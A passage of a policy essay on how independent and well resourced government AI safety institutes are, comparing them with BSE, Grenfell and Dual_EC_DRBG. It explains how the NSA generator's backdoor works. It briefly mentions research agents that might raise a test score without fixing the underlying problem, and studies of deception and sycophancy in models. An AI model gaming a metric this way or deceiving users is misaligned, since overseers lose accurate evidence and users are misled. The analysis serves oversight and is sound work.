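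Scientists' protests have had less effect at the CDC. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the agency on vaccines. In August the White House dismissed the CDC's director, Susan Monarez, less than a month after the Senate confirmed her. Monarez told senators that Kennedy had demanded that she approve vaccine recommendations in advance and dismiss senior scientists without cause. Kennedy disputed her account. Several senior officials resigned in protest, but the White House did not reinstate her. That November the agency changed its website to say that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" was not based on evidence, although large studies have found no link.

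### BSE and the campaign of reassurance

British government vets identified a new brain disease in cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), in November 1986. They worked for the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, which was responsible for both the prosperity of farming and much of food safety. An inquiry under Lord Phillips, a senior judge, later found that in the first half of 1987 the ministry restricted what its vets could tell outsiders, partly out of concern for exports. The ministry did not consult the health department until March 1988.

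The ministry did take precautions. In 1988 it banned the cattle feed that was spreading BSE, and in 1989 it banned the most dangerous organs from human food. A scientific working party had told ministers that the risk to people was remote, but that the consequences would be extremely serious if this judgement was wrong. Ministers repeated the first half of this advice much more often than the second. In March 1996 they had to announce that BSE had probably infected people. The human form of the disease has since killed 178 people in Britain.

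Phillips's report of October 2000 was milder than many people expected. The inquiry found that the government had not lied, since it believed what it said about the risk, and that the ministry had not made a policy of favouring farmers over consumers. The main mistake was the campaign of reassurance. Officials were so worried about a public overreaction that they played down their uncertainty, and people who believed there was no danger were less careful about enforcing the precautions. Conflicting roles can therefore do harm even when officials are honest, because a ministry that has to protect an industry's sales will notice the damage from a false alarm sooner than the damage from a missed danger.

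Ministers reformed the system before Phillips reported. In 1997 the nutrition scientist Philip James wrote a plan for a separate food agency. Marketing Week's *A Grubby Business* quotes a passage in which James complained of secrecy and of a widespread belief that political and industrial interests determined decisions on food safety. In a written answer in Hansard's *Food Standards Agency*, the minister Jeff Rooker explained that the agency could publish its advice to ministers even if they disagreed with it. Ministers could give the agency orders only if it appeared to be going beyond its legal role.

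The Food Standards Agency opened in April 2000 as a department not headed by a minister. It answered to Parliament through health ministers, held its board meetings in public and published its research. The National Audit Office, the spending watchdog, reviewed the agency's early record in *Improving Service Delivery* (2003). The share of people confident in the agency's work on food safety rose from 50% to 60% between 2000 and 2002. Only a third thought its information was independent and unbiased, while 28% thought it reflected the government's views and 23% the food industry's.

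John Krebs, the first chair of the Food Standards Agency, wrote in *Establishing a single, independent food standards agency* that the agency had increased public trust. The surveys support this, but they measure the agency's reputation, and people can trust a body that is wrong. The agency's right to publish is better evidence of independence, because it limits what a minister can do. That right did not protect the agency's remit, however, and in 2010 a new government moved nutrition policy in England to the health department and much of food labelling to the agriculture ministry's successor.

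The United States had made a similar division in 1974, when Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave regulation to a new commission.

### The generator that NIST withdrew

Computers need unpredictable numbers to make encryption keys. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four ways to generate them. One, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones. The law required NIST to consult the NSA on such standards. NIST had chosen its main cipher in an open contest a few years earlier, but it held no contest for this generator.

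Dual_EC_DRBG uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a curve whose points mathematicians can add together by a set rule. Adding P to itself s times gives the point sP. If s is large, anyone can calculate sP from s, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from sP to s. The generator starts with a secret number s₀ and calculates

s₁ = x(s₀P)

where x means the point's horizontal coordinate. It then outputs all but 16 bits of x(s₁Q), and calculates its next secret number as s₂ = x(s₁P).

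This is safe if nobody knows how P and Q are related. But suppose that the person who chose them first picked a secret number d and made P = dQ. Then

s₁P = s₁(dQ) = d(s₁Q)

An eavesdropper who knows d can take one output and try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits to recover the point s₁Q. Multiplying it by d gives s₁P, and therefore s₂. The eavesdropper can then predict every later number the generator produces. People who do not know d would see nothing wrong.

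Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out at a conference in 2007. They did not claim that anyone knew d, and NIST left the generator in its standard for six more years. In September 2013, newspapers citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden reported that the NSA had planted a weakness in the generator. NIST advised people that month to stop using it and withdrew it in April 2014. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, states flatly that the NSA inserted a back door. Nobody has published d, so the proof is incomplete, but the innocent explanations are weak.

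The weakness also helped an intruder. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper disclosed that someone had broken in and altered its firewall software. Researchers found that one change had replaced the point Q that Juniper used in Dual_EC_DRBG, which would have let whoever chose the new point read supposedly private traffic.

Outside experts reviewed the affair for NIST's Visiting Committee, the successor of the one that had backed Astin. In 2014 they concluded that NIST could take the NSA's advice but needed enough cryptographers of its own to assess that advice and, if necessary, reject it. This was a sensible remedy, but the mathematics had been public since 2007, so more cryptographers would have helped only if NIST's managers had acted on what they were told.

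### Twenty-six years of suspicion about the curves

After 2013 people became more suspicious of other NSA contributions, especially a set of elliptic curves that NIST had adopted in 2000. Koblitz and Menezes, in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (2015), recall that supporters of a rival system had already accused the NSA of putting a back door in an earlier NIST signature standard.

Each disputed curve started from a seed, a number that a standard procedure scrambled to produce part of the curve's equation. The NSA had supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from. If it secretly knew how to break a few rare curves, it could have tried one seed after another until it got a curve it could break. The security engineer Steve Weis asked NIST for its records, and in 2019 NIST replied that it had none, according to the correspondence in *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime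 Field SEED Parameters*.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) showed that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that someone had started from a computer's clock. Valsorda confirmed this in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026) by writing a separate program that produced the same seeds. The seed for the P-256 curve, for example, came from a clock reading of 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

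The finding makes a back door much less plausible, because it leaves so little room for choice. Suppose that the NSA could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable seeds that followed from it. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so it had

63 million × 16 ≈ 1 billion ≈ 2³⁰

seeds to choose from. The most serious attack that cryptographers had proposed needed about 2⁷⁰, a trillion times as many. Valsorda still can't explain why the NSA published only about half of the seeds that passed the known checks.

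The NSA therefore appears to have acted honestly over the curves, but for 26 years NIST had no evidence to defend them with. An AI institute that receives secret test questions or threat assessments from an intelligence agency could avoid this problem by recording how the agency produced them, even if it cannot publish the record for decades.

### Fire tests for paying customers

The Building Research Establishment (BRE) was a government laboratory until ministers privatised it in 1997. It continued to advise the government on fire safety, and for many years it was the only organisation in Britain that could run the standard large-scale fire test for the outer walls of tall buildings. Manufacturers paid for these tests and installed their own materials on a test wall several metres high. BRE staff then lit a fire at the base and measured how far and how fast the flames spread.

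In June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower in London and killed 72 people. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, blamed decades of government failure and the dishonesty of manufacturers, among other causes. Its findings on the Building Research Establishment (BRE) include poor science, weak supervision and a desire to accommodate existing customers. The Construction Index's *Grenfell report exposes BRE post privatisation failings* reprints these findings at length.

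Celotex made most of the tower's insulation. In February 2014 a wall containing its product failed BRE's test. The inquiry found that Phil Clark, who managed the test hall, advised Celotex on how to improve the wall for a second attempt, which Clark denied. In May Celotex added fire-resistant boards that neither the test report nor the later classification report mentioned. The inquiry found that Clark knew about them. The second wall passed, which allowed Celotex to market its insulation for tall buildings even though the wall tested differed from the one in the report.

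BRE had been too obliging before. In 2007 a wall with insulation from another company, Kingspan, failed a fire test badly. BRE staff told Kingspan privately that the insulation had kept burning after they put out the test fire, but at the company's insistence, the written report said only that the wall as a whole had not met the criteria.

Better procedures could have prevented some of this. BRE did not train its test staff to read architectural drawings, so they could not check that a wall matched its description. Clark had no training in impartiality and, according to the inquiry, did not know where to draw the line between explaining a test and helping a customer pass it.

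The government was also a customer, and BRE served it badly too. In 2001 BRE tested aluminium panels with a plastic core, the type later fitted to Grenfell Tower, and they burned fiercely. The inquiry found that BRE did not clearly warn the department responsible for building rules, which had no fire scientists of its own. The department did not publish the result. In its investigations of real fires, BRE repeatedly endorsed the existing rules without good grounds. One of these investigations concerned a fire in 1991, when the government still owned BRE, so privatisation cannot explain all of BRE's failures.

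BRE welcomed the inquiry's report and promised to review its recommendations. The inquiry wanted a single construction regulator under one minister, according to Housing Today's *Construction’s day of reckoning as Grenfell Inquiry finds severe failings across industry*. The regulator would also take over testing and certification, but the inquiry did not ask the state to take BRE back into public ownership, as the historian Shane Ewen notes in *Grenfell inquiry*, an article on johansen.se. The government accepted a single regulator in 2025 but refused to let it test and certify products, because the regulator would then have to regulate its own work.

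### The British and American institutes under ministers

AISI's change of name in February 2025 altered its work less than some critics feared. The UK government had included both safety and security in AISI's remit from the start, and its research on loss of control continued. But ministers announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The AI Now Institute's *Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* objected to another part of the change, AISI's partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory. AI Now, an American research group, saw the partnership as a turn towards the military use of AI, which has serious security risks of its own.

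The American renaming came with a sharper political message. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and that this would no longer hold back innovators. In its best-known early evaluation, in September 2025, CAISI found the Chinese company DeepSeek's models less capable and less secure than American ones. The finding may well be right, but it was also welcome to Lutnick, who was glad to publicise it. A damaging report on a leading American model shortly before a major release would be a much better test of CAISI's independence.

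AISI has had something closer to such a test. Its directors' letter of November 2026 warned that AI could outpace human control, an inconvenient message for a government that wants more people to use AI. The prime minister chose to publish the letter the next day. AISI is part of a ministry and, unlike the Food Standards Agency, has no legal right to publish advice that ministers would prefer to keep private.

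Both institutes also have parent departments that promote AI. When ministers renamed AISI, they told Parliament that their plan for AI-led growth could not succeed unless they reduced AI's risks (UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). The press announcement, reproduced in ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*, added that a revitalised institute would boost public confidence in AI and drive its uptake. It is reasonable to hope that good safety work will make people more willing to use AI, but the agriculture ministry also wanted to maintain public confidence, which made it reluctant to discuss its doubts about beef.

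AISI's move to the Cabinet Office does not remove the conflict, because the Cabinet Office also promotes AI. In a September letter from there to a parliamentary committee, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), said that the government's overriding priority was the safety and security of the British people. CAISI's position is more awkward because the Department of Commerce, which exists largely to help American business, told it both to test American technology and to resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of that technology.

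### Intelligence partners and voluntary access

AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which belongs to the intelligence agency GCHQ. Like the NSA, GCHQ both protects communications and breaks into them. If AISI found a way to make a widely used model leak its users' data, the developer would want to know at once, but an intelligence agency might prefer to exploit the flaw for a while. GCHQ has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose the flaws it finds, and says it normally does. AISI should have its own rule of telling the developer, and someone outside the intelligence agencies should have to approve any exception in writing.

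CAISI probably depends more on its partners, because other agencies supply much of the secret knowledge for the taskforce it leads. It is part of the laboratory that accepted Dual_EC_DRBG. It has far fewer weapons specialists than those agencies, so it may struggle to tell when their advice is wrong or self-interested. An agency might exaggerate a model's usefulness to attackers to keep the model from rivals, or understate that usefulness because the agency wants to use the model itself. There is no public evidence that either has happened.

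AI developers don't pay AISI or CAISI for tests, so neither institute has BRE's commercial motive. But the developers provide the models, and two of them also give credits to the new AI Biosecurity Lab. A developer that dislikes a report could give the institute less time to test its next model before release, or a more restricted version of it. The developer would not need to threaten anyone, because the staff would know that next year's work depended on the relationship.

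AISI also helps companies improve the safeguards it tests. This is useful, and computer security testers normally tell developers how an attack succeeded. It differs from Clark's advice to Celotex because AISI issues no certificate for a company to show its customers. But if ministers or insurers began to treat an AISI test as a pass, AISI would need separate staff for testing and advising. Testers would also have to record exactly which version of the model and safeguards they had examined, which BRE failed to do with the walls it tested.

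AISI's trend reports do not name the models. This makes it easier for companies to cooperate, but customers cannot tell which product did badly. Kingspan wanted similar vagueness from BRE in 2007. AISI has better reasons, since details of a successful attack may help criminals, but naming a company is rarely dangerous in itself once the company has had time to fix the problem.

### Whether AISI is fit for purpose

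By October 2026 critics were asking whether AISI was fit for purpose, and most of their complaints were about its powers. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research group, had set out the case in July. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the group called AISI's technical capacity world-class but said that AISI relied on companies' goodwill and had no connection to regulatory action. It proposed a dedicated regulator that could compel developers to provide models for testing, set conditions for release and step in when a model caused harm.

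In a report on evaluations two years earlier, the Ada Lovelace Institute had also questioned how much the tests could prove. It argued that laboratory tests were useful but not enough to judge safety, which depends on where and how people use a model. UKAuthority's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges evaluations of advanced AI* lists its recommendations, which included tests designed for particular settings and possible powers to block unsafe releases. But if a laboratory test is a poor guide to what happens in use, a regulator should be cautious about blocking a model because of one. It would do better to combine the tests with incident reports and the power to act after release.

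Ministers had resisted giving AISI legal powers. When asked about this in July 2025, the minister Feryal Clark said that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point where people use them (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). That approach works reasonably well for a medical device or a bank's lending software, but less well for a general-purpose model that could help with a cyber-attack on any of the businesses those regulators oversee.

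The government's position has since softened. According to ITPro's *Reports*, Narayan said ministers would consider compulsory testing before release if it seemed likely to help, but also stressed that Britain's existing access was unusual, since only the United States had anything similar. In the September letter, Narayan told the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee that the government was considering the full range of interventions, and agreed to meet the committee in October. The committee's report the following month took much the same view as the Ada Lovelace Institute.

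Defenders of voluntary access reasonably argue that companies may show more to a friendly tester than to a regulator, and AISI has seen more unreleased models than almost any other public body. But the White House's request in September showed that a foreign government could interrupt this access even when the companies were willing. A British law would not settle such a dispute, but it would give companies a reason to refuse the request and give ministers something to bargain with.

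### Which protections worked

The older cases offer some evidence on the protections that people now propose for AI institutes.

| Protection | Where it existed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Founding statute | National Bureau of Standards | The commerce secretary could still remove the director, but the outside committee in the statute helped to bring him back |
| Senate confirmation | CDC | The White House removed the director within a month |
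| Right to publish advice | Food Standards Agency | Ministers could not suppress the agency's advice, but later narrowed its remit |
| Separate ministry | Food Standards Agency | The formal conflict ended, but most people still did not see the agency as independent |
| Legal access | Food Standards Agency | Staff could sample food without the producer's agreement |

A statute would make AISI harder to close quickly, but the record suggests that what the statute says would matter more than having one. The most useful provision would be an outside committee with the right to see secret results and question staff without ministers present. Bronk could bargain with Weeks because Weeks, as secretary, needed scientists' approval and could not get it elsewhere. Such a committee has less influence over a government that does not care what scientists think, as the CDC's recent experience shows.

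Moving AISI to another ministry would have a drawback. The Food Standards Agency went to health ministers because their department did not have to look after farmers. No British department is as clearly detached from AI, because all of them are supposed to use more of it. AISI could become a department without a minister, like the food agency, but it might lose the access to the prime minister that got its November letter read so quickly. A right to publish would reduce the conflict of interest with fewer drawbacks, and AISI could have it under any of these arrangements.

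The right to publish might have shortened several of these disputes. It would have kept the battery circular in print and let government vets discuss BSE with other scientists months earlier. A duty to publish complete results would have revealed Kingspan's burning insulation and the panels that failed in 2001. That duty would have helped less with Dual_EC_DRBG, because outsiders had already published the problem and NIST did not act. To address such cases, an institute also needs a duty to publicly answer serious technical criticism within a fixed time.

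But while access remains voluntary, an institute that uses its right to publish may lose access to the next model. The Food Standards Agency never had this problem, because its staff could buy a chicken in a shop and measure its water content. Parliament could secure AISI's access by making pre-deployment testing by the institute a condition of selling a frontier model in Britain. AISI would then publish its findings under the model's name, perhaps 90 days after telling the developer, and withhold only the details that would help an attacker. A company could respond by keeping its model out of Britain, so the condition would work much better if several large markets adopted it together.

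## Whether government can keep up in staff, computing and speed

An institute's right to see models and publish results is of little use if its staff don't understand the models. Sceptics expect government institutes to fall behind, because companies pay researchers far more, own far more computers and release new models every few months. They argue that by the time officials have approved a budget, hired a team and designed a test, developers will have released newer models.

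Anthropic spends roughly as much in half a day as AISI plans to spend in a year. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, which implies spending of about $17.6 billion, or $190 million a day. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because AISI does not have to train frontier models or run them for millions of customers. But older public laboratories also had trouble keeping up, and reviewers have spent decades explaining why.

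### A review every working day

A Secretary of Energy Advisory Board task force led by Robert Galvin of Motorola studied ten of the US energy department's laboratories and published its findings in *Alternative Futures for the Department of Energy National Laboratories* (1995). Each laboratory went through 200 to 400 oversight reviews a year, or about one every working day. Some had to follow around 30,000 separate requirements, and a single audit team could have 150 members. After an employee of one contractor had a car accident, everyone who drove on laboratory business had to take defensive driving lessons.

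The extra rules did not clearly make anyone safer. At 13 laboratories, spending on environment, safety and health doubled between 1985 and 1990, while lost working days and radiation exposure stayed the same or rose.

Galvin's task force concluded that government ownership and operation of the laboratories "does not work well", although contractors were supposed to operate them. It wanted one or more non-profit corporations to take over most of the laboratories, with the department as their customer, much as Rothschild had proposed in Britain. The government never made this change. The task force had predicted that it would make the laboratories 20 to 50% more effective, but that figure relied partly on guesses by laboratory employees, who had reason to want fewer rules.

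Twenty years later, the Commission to Review the Effectiveness of the National Energy Laboratories (2015) visited all 17 laboratories and found similar problems. It also found more than 50 earlier reports that had made much the same recommendations without producing thorough reform. The commission called the staff time lost to micromanagement a "stealth overhead". It proposed a small standing group to check whether anyone acted on its advice, so that Congress would not need to keep creating commissions.

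*DOE Responds to Commission Finding Dysfunctional Relationship Between Department and National Labs* (Ambrose, 2016) reports that the department and two of its advisory bodies largely agreed with the commission. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, disagreed. Its *Energy lab commission appeals for more trust less oversight* pointed out that the three weapons laboratories had incurred two-thirds of all financial penalties over the previous two decades. Some of that is to be expected, because these laboratories are large and handle dangerous materials, but it is a good reason to supervise hazardous work more closely than other work. The commission wanted lighter rules for work that was neither classified nor especially dangerous.

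This evidence only partly supports the sceptics. Heavy supervision had made the laboratories slower and more expensive, but the commission still judged their research to be of high quality. Overhead rates outside the weapons laboratories were comparable to those at leading universities.

The same treatment would hurt a small institute more. If 200 reviews a year each took five days of staff time, they would take 1,000 days in total, the work of four or five people. Livermore, with nearly 10,000 employees, could easily absorb this, but AISI would lose about 4% of its technical staff. One outside committee with real powers would therefore be better than many auditors.

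### Leaking buildings and Treasury rules

Laboratories also lose equipment and time when governments neglect their buildings. The National Academies' *Technical Assessment of the Capital Facility Needs* (2023) found that 63% of the research facilities at NIST, which houses CAISI, failed the Commerce Department's own standard for acceptable condition. NIST had lost the Kibble balance, an electromagnetic weighing instrument that had helped scientists redefine the kilogram, in a flood. Poor control of temperature and humidity delayed both a reference material for infant formula and sensors that the government uses to identify nuclear materials.

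NIST staff estimated that they lost 10 to 40% of their efficiency to such problems, and typically about 20%. People in offices probably lose less than people in laboratories. But a 20% loss across NIST's 3,500 federal employees would equal the work of 700 people, several times the size of AISI's technical staff.

NIST's Visiting Committee had warned Congress about the agency's facilities every year for two decades, and in 2002 it called their funding "alarming". By 2023 the maintenance backlog had reached $834 million, according to Federal News Network's *Leaky roofs, power outages are symptoms of deferred maintenance at NIST*. Although the committee's predecessor had helped save a director's job in 1953, the modern committee could not secure the repairs. CAISI can test most models without a humidity-controlled room, but it needs computers, which go out of date much faster than buildings.

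British public laboratories have more trouble with pay and purchasing. The biologist Paul Nurse, who reviewed them for the UK government in the *Independent Review of the UK's Research, Development and Innovation Organisational Landscape* (2023), found that pay controls designed for ministry officials made it hard to attract and keep specialists. A requirement to put purchases out to full tender caused delays. The laboratories could bid for grants from the main public research funder, but it paid only 70 to 80% of a project's cost, and many had no surplus to cover the rest. Nurse also heard that some departments were unsure what their laboratories should be delivering.

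Nurse blamed the Treasury for many of these restrictions and wanted them relaxed. The review also recommended reforming or closing laboratories that had outlived their purpose, and spending any savings on other research. The combination is useful because a laboratory with more freedom over pay and spending should have to show that it still deserves its funding.

### The Alan Turing Institute and language models

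When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Britain already had a national institute for AI, the Alan Turing Institute. It opened in 2015 as a partnership between universities and a government research council, at first to study data science. In a June 2023 report, the former prime minister Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague wrote that the institute had "demonstrably not kept the UK at the cutting edge", according to Verdict. *How not to build an AI Institute* (2025) quotes their complaint that the institute's latest strategy made little or no mention of large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. It also quotes Martin Goodson, then of the Royal Statistical Society, who called the institute "at best irrelevant" to modern AI in Britain.

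Blair and Hague's report also made this complaint about the strategies of Cambridge University and the British government. The report proposed Sentinel, so Blair and Hague had a reason to stress the existing institute's failings. A panel of experts reviewed the institute's first five years for EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024). According to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024), the panel found clear value in the institute's work but thought its governance was holding it back. More than a dozen universities had a stake in the institute. Its researchers had also done good work on other kinds of AI, including a weather forecasting system called Aardvark.

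This is a fair defence of the institute's research, but a weaker one of its advice to government. People can see that large language models are improving quickly without training one themselves. OpenAI described GPT-3 publicly in 2020, and a few people who followed the field closely could have warned ministers well before ChatGPT was released.

The government's remedy was to change the institute's mission. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then science secretary, told it to concentrate on defence and security and suggested that its long-term funding could be reviewed. The institute agreed to do more defence work but wanted to continue some projects in health and the environment (Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure*). Its chief executive, Jean Innes, announced in September that she would resign, after months of staff unrest over job cuts and cancelled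 projects. Kyle also left his post that month (Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*).

In 2026 another review found scientific excellence at the Alan Turing Institute but judged its strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". UKRI, the main public research funder, lists the review's recommendations in *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. They include a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence. UKRI said it would help the institute develop a plan by September. At the end of November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (2026) reported a reviewer's assessment of "positive progress" on value for money.

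Ordering the institute to concentrate on defence was an odd response to the complaint that it had missed a major change in AI, since a narrower mission could make it easier to miss the next one. The review also recommended bringing back outside scientific advice, which seems more likely to help. The institute has begun to recruit for the work critics said it had neglected. In October 2026 it advertised for a distinguished scientist in language modelling, at £96,000 to £115,000 a year (The Alan Turing Institute's *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*).

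### How AISI hires, and whom it loses

AISI began eight years after the Turing Institute, inside a ministry, where the pay problem Nurse described should have been at its worst, but ministers added a special allowance to its salaries. In 2025 AISI advertised technical posts at £65,000 to £145,000 a year. At the top level, the ordinary Civil Service salary was only £68,770, and the allowance more than doubled it. AISI could therefore offer more than the Turing Institute offered a distinguished scientist in 2026, even though the Turing Institute is a charity and doesn't have to follow a ministry's pay scale.

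Developers still pay much more. In 2025 Anthropic often advertised research posts at over $300,000, not counting shares. But AISI attracted people who had worked at leading companies, including Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. Some researchers will accept a lower salary to work on public safety, see several companies' unreleased models and advise a prime minister, so the allowance only had to raise pay to a level they would accept.

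Keeping senior people has been harder. Within about a year, AISI changed its director, chief scientist and chief technology officer. Irving and others from the alignment team have left. Leung stepped back as chief technology officer at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office, and is now vice-chair while holding a part-time fellowship at Stanford.

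This would worry any organisation of AISI's size, but an institute can plan for people to leave, as the CDC does with the two-year posts in its Epidemic Intelligence Service. AISI could offer two- or three-year posts to people from universities and companies, while permanent staff keep the records and maintain the tests. The danger is that someone testing a company's model may hope to work there next. AISI should at least keep staff who are negotiating for a job with a developer away from that developer's models.

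### The computing that testing needs

AISI has priority access to Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips, which it shares with researchers from across the country. That is a lot of computing power for a public body, but in 2024 the AI company xAI opened a data centre with about 100,000 chips of the same generation, and developers have since built much larger ones.

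Whether AISI has enough depends on what it wants to do. Training a language model takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Running the finished model on T tokens takes about 2NT. The cost of a test, as a share of the cost of training, is therefore

2NT / 6ND = T / 3D

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, the open model that three institutes tested in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. A thousand attempts at a hacking task, at 5 million tokens each, would use 5 billion tokens. The ratio is then

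5 billion / (3 × 15.6 trillion) ≈ 0.0001

or about a hundredth of 1%. Long tasks cost more than this simple formula suggests, but even ten times the estimate would be only a tenth of 1%. Developers also usually run their closed models on their own computers during AISI's tests.

Training the same model took Meta 30.84 million hours of chip time. Isambard-AI would have needed

30.84 million / 5,448 ≈ 5,660 hours

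or nearly eight months, if nobody else used it and its chips were about as fast as Meta's. By then the model would have been well behind the frontier. AISI can therefore test frontier models and experiment on smaller ones, but it cannot realistically train a frontier model to find out whether a different method would have made it safer. Only the developers can do that, unless the government pays for far more computing.

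The same division helps explain how AISI has kept up with new releases. It published results for GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks after OpenAI released the model in November 2026, and it tested Kimi K3 before the planned release of its weights. This is much faster than the weapons laboratories' 14-month assessments. AISI can work this quickly because it already has the tasks and software and only has to run each new model through them.

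Building harder tasks takes longer, and it needs people more than chips. Suppose that AISI wants 50 new cyber tasks that each take an expert 40 hours, and that three experts attempt each one to establish how hard it is. That comes to

50 × 40 × 3 = 6,000 hours

or nearly four years of expert work, before anyone has tested a model. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every few months, so does the cost of timing people on tasks at the models' level. AISI will probably have to time fewer people, or estimate how long a task would take from its separate parts, and accept more uncertainty.

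### How many people would be enough

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes in other dangerous industries. They concluded that a public body's capacity should grow with an industry's risk and size, and should also reflect how concentrated its market is. On that basis, a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of employees to audit advanced AI, as it does for nuclear safety and the life sciences.

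The estimate relies on a rough analogy with nuclear inspection. A nuclear inspector visits reactors that stay in one place for decades, while an AI auditor has to examine a handful of companies whose products change several times a year. The figure also covers only audits. An institute that invents safety methods or investigates incidents would need more people, along with spare capacity for emergencies, as the CDC's test failure showed.

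Even so, hundreds of people is a modest number for a government. AISI already has more than a hundred technical staff, in a smaller country. If a specialist costs £200,000 a year, including overheads, the £120 million the chancellor added in October would pay for 150 more people for four years. Some of that money will go on other things, and AISI might struggle to find 150 suitable people. But AISI would not need to match a developer's total workforce to reach the size Stein and colleagues suggest.

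### When agents do the research

AI agents may reduce the need for staff. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had agents at Anthropic work on ten problems in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

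AI agents could help an institute with too few people. Any institute can download small open models, which need little computing by a developer's standards. AISI could have agents work through a list of known weaknesses in safeguards, or repeat published experiments that nobody has had time to check. Its staff would still have to check whether the agents had improved a score without fixing the problem, for example by testing the result on questions the agents had never seen.

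The paper deals with failures that had already been characterised well enough to measure, a limitation stated in its title. An agent could therefore try an idea, check whether the measurement improved and try again. Much of the work on more capable systems has no such measure yet, so a person has to decide which ideas are worth pursuing.

Models have so far been poor at that kind of judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Wang (2026) repeated the test on three newer models. Two scored near chance and one scored below it.

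With only 92 pairs, small differences mean little. Someone who tossed a coin would score 50% on average, with a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 5.2 percentage points

so a score anywhere between about 40% and 60% could easily be luck. The newer models may therefore be no worse than the older one, and even the best result is only weak evidence of any skill. The experts' labels are also opinions, and a proposal that experts dislike sometimes turns out to be right, as Whittle's jet engine did. But an institute that let today's models choose among 800 grant applications would be taking a large risk.

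A simple formula shows why this matters. If agents can do a share a of a research team's work, and do it k times as fast, the whole team speeds up by

1 / ((1 − a) + a/k)

Suppose running experiments takes 70% of a team's time, and choosing questions and checking results takes the other 30%. Agents that run experiments ten times as fast would make the team 1 / (0.3 + 0.07) ≈ 2.7 times as fast. Infinitely fast agents would raise this only to 1 / 0.3 ≈ 3.3.

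The same limit applies to developers. Their extra computing lets them run more agents, but while people still have to do the judging, their advantage is smaller than one would expect from the difference in budgets. A public institute with a hundred good researchers can then remain useful if they spend their time choosing and checking work and leave the routine experiments to agents. This is another reason for AISI to worry about losing senior staff, who are probably its best judges.

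Agents could worsen an institute's shortage of computing. The institute would have to pay for the agents as well as for the experiments they run, and agents can propose experiments much faster than Isambard-AI can finish them. The strongest agents also belong to the companies AISI tests, so in a dispute with a developer AISI could lose its agents as well as its access to new models. Agents based on open-weight models would avoid that dependence, but they would be some months behind the strongest ones.

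If models learn to judge proposals as well as experts do, computing rather than people will limit research, and whoever has the most computing will gain the most. AISI would then be at a much greater disadvantage than it is now. A supercomputer takes a year or two to plan and build, so ministers cannot safely wait for models to score better on TASTE before deciding how much computing AISI should have.

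## Running dangerous tests and investigating failures

An AI safety institute has to run some tests that could hurt people outside it. To find out how much damage a model could do in a cyber-attack, testers have to let it attack something, usually with the developer's safeguards switched off. Governments have often given hazardous work to their own laboratories because they trusted nobody else with it. Some of those laboratories have had serious accidents, and AISI had one in July 2026.

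### The drain at Pirbright

On 3 August 2007 scientists at the Institute for Animal Health in Pirbright, Surrey, found foot-and-mouth disease in samples from a nearby cattle farm. Within a day they had identified the strain, and their own site was the only place in Britain known to hold it. A public research council owned the site and leased it to the institute, which sublet part of it to Merial, a private vaccine company. Only the institute and Merial had licences to work with the live virus in the country.

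The biologist Brian Spratt, who led one of the investigations, explained in *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus* (2007) that Merial grew the virus in batches of 6,000 litres. It disinfected its waste with chemicals and sent it through a pipe to a final treatment plant run by the institute. At that scale some virus probably survived the disinfectant, so the pipe had to be watertight, but it was old and leaking. The most likely explanation was that virus seeped into the soil and builders' vehicles carried it towards the farm.

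The Health and Safety Executive (2007), Britain's workplace safety regulator, also blamed the pipework. It thought the virus had probably come from Merial but could not be certain, according to Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published* (2007). Genetic tests could not confirm the source because the outbreak virus differed from Merial's stock at five points in its sequence and from the institute's at six.

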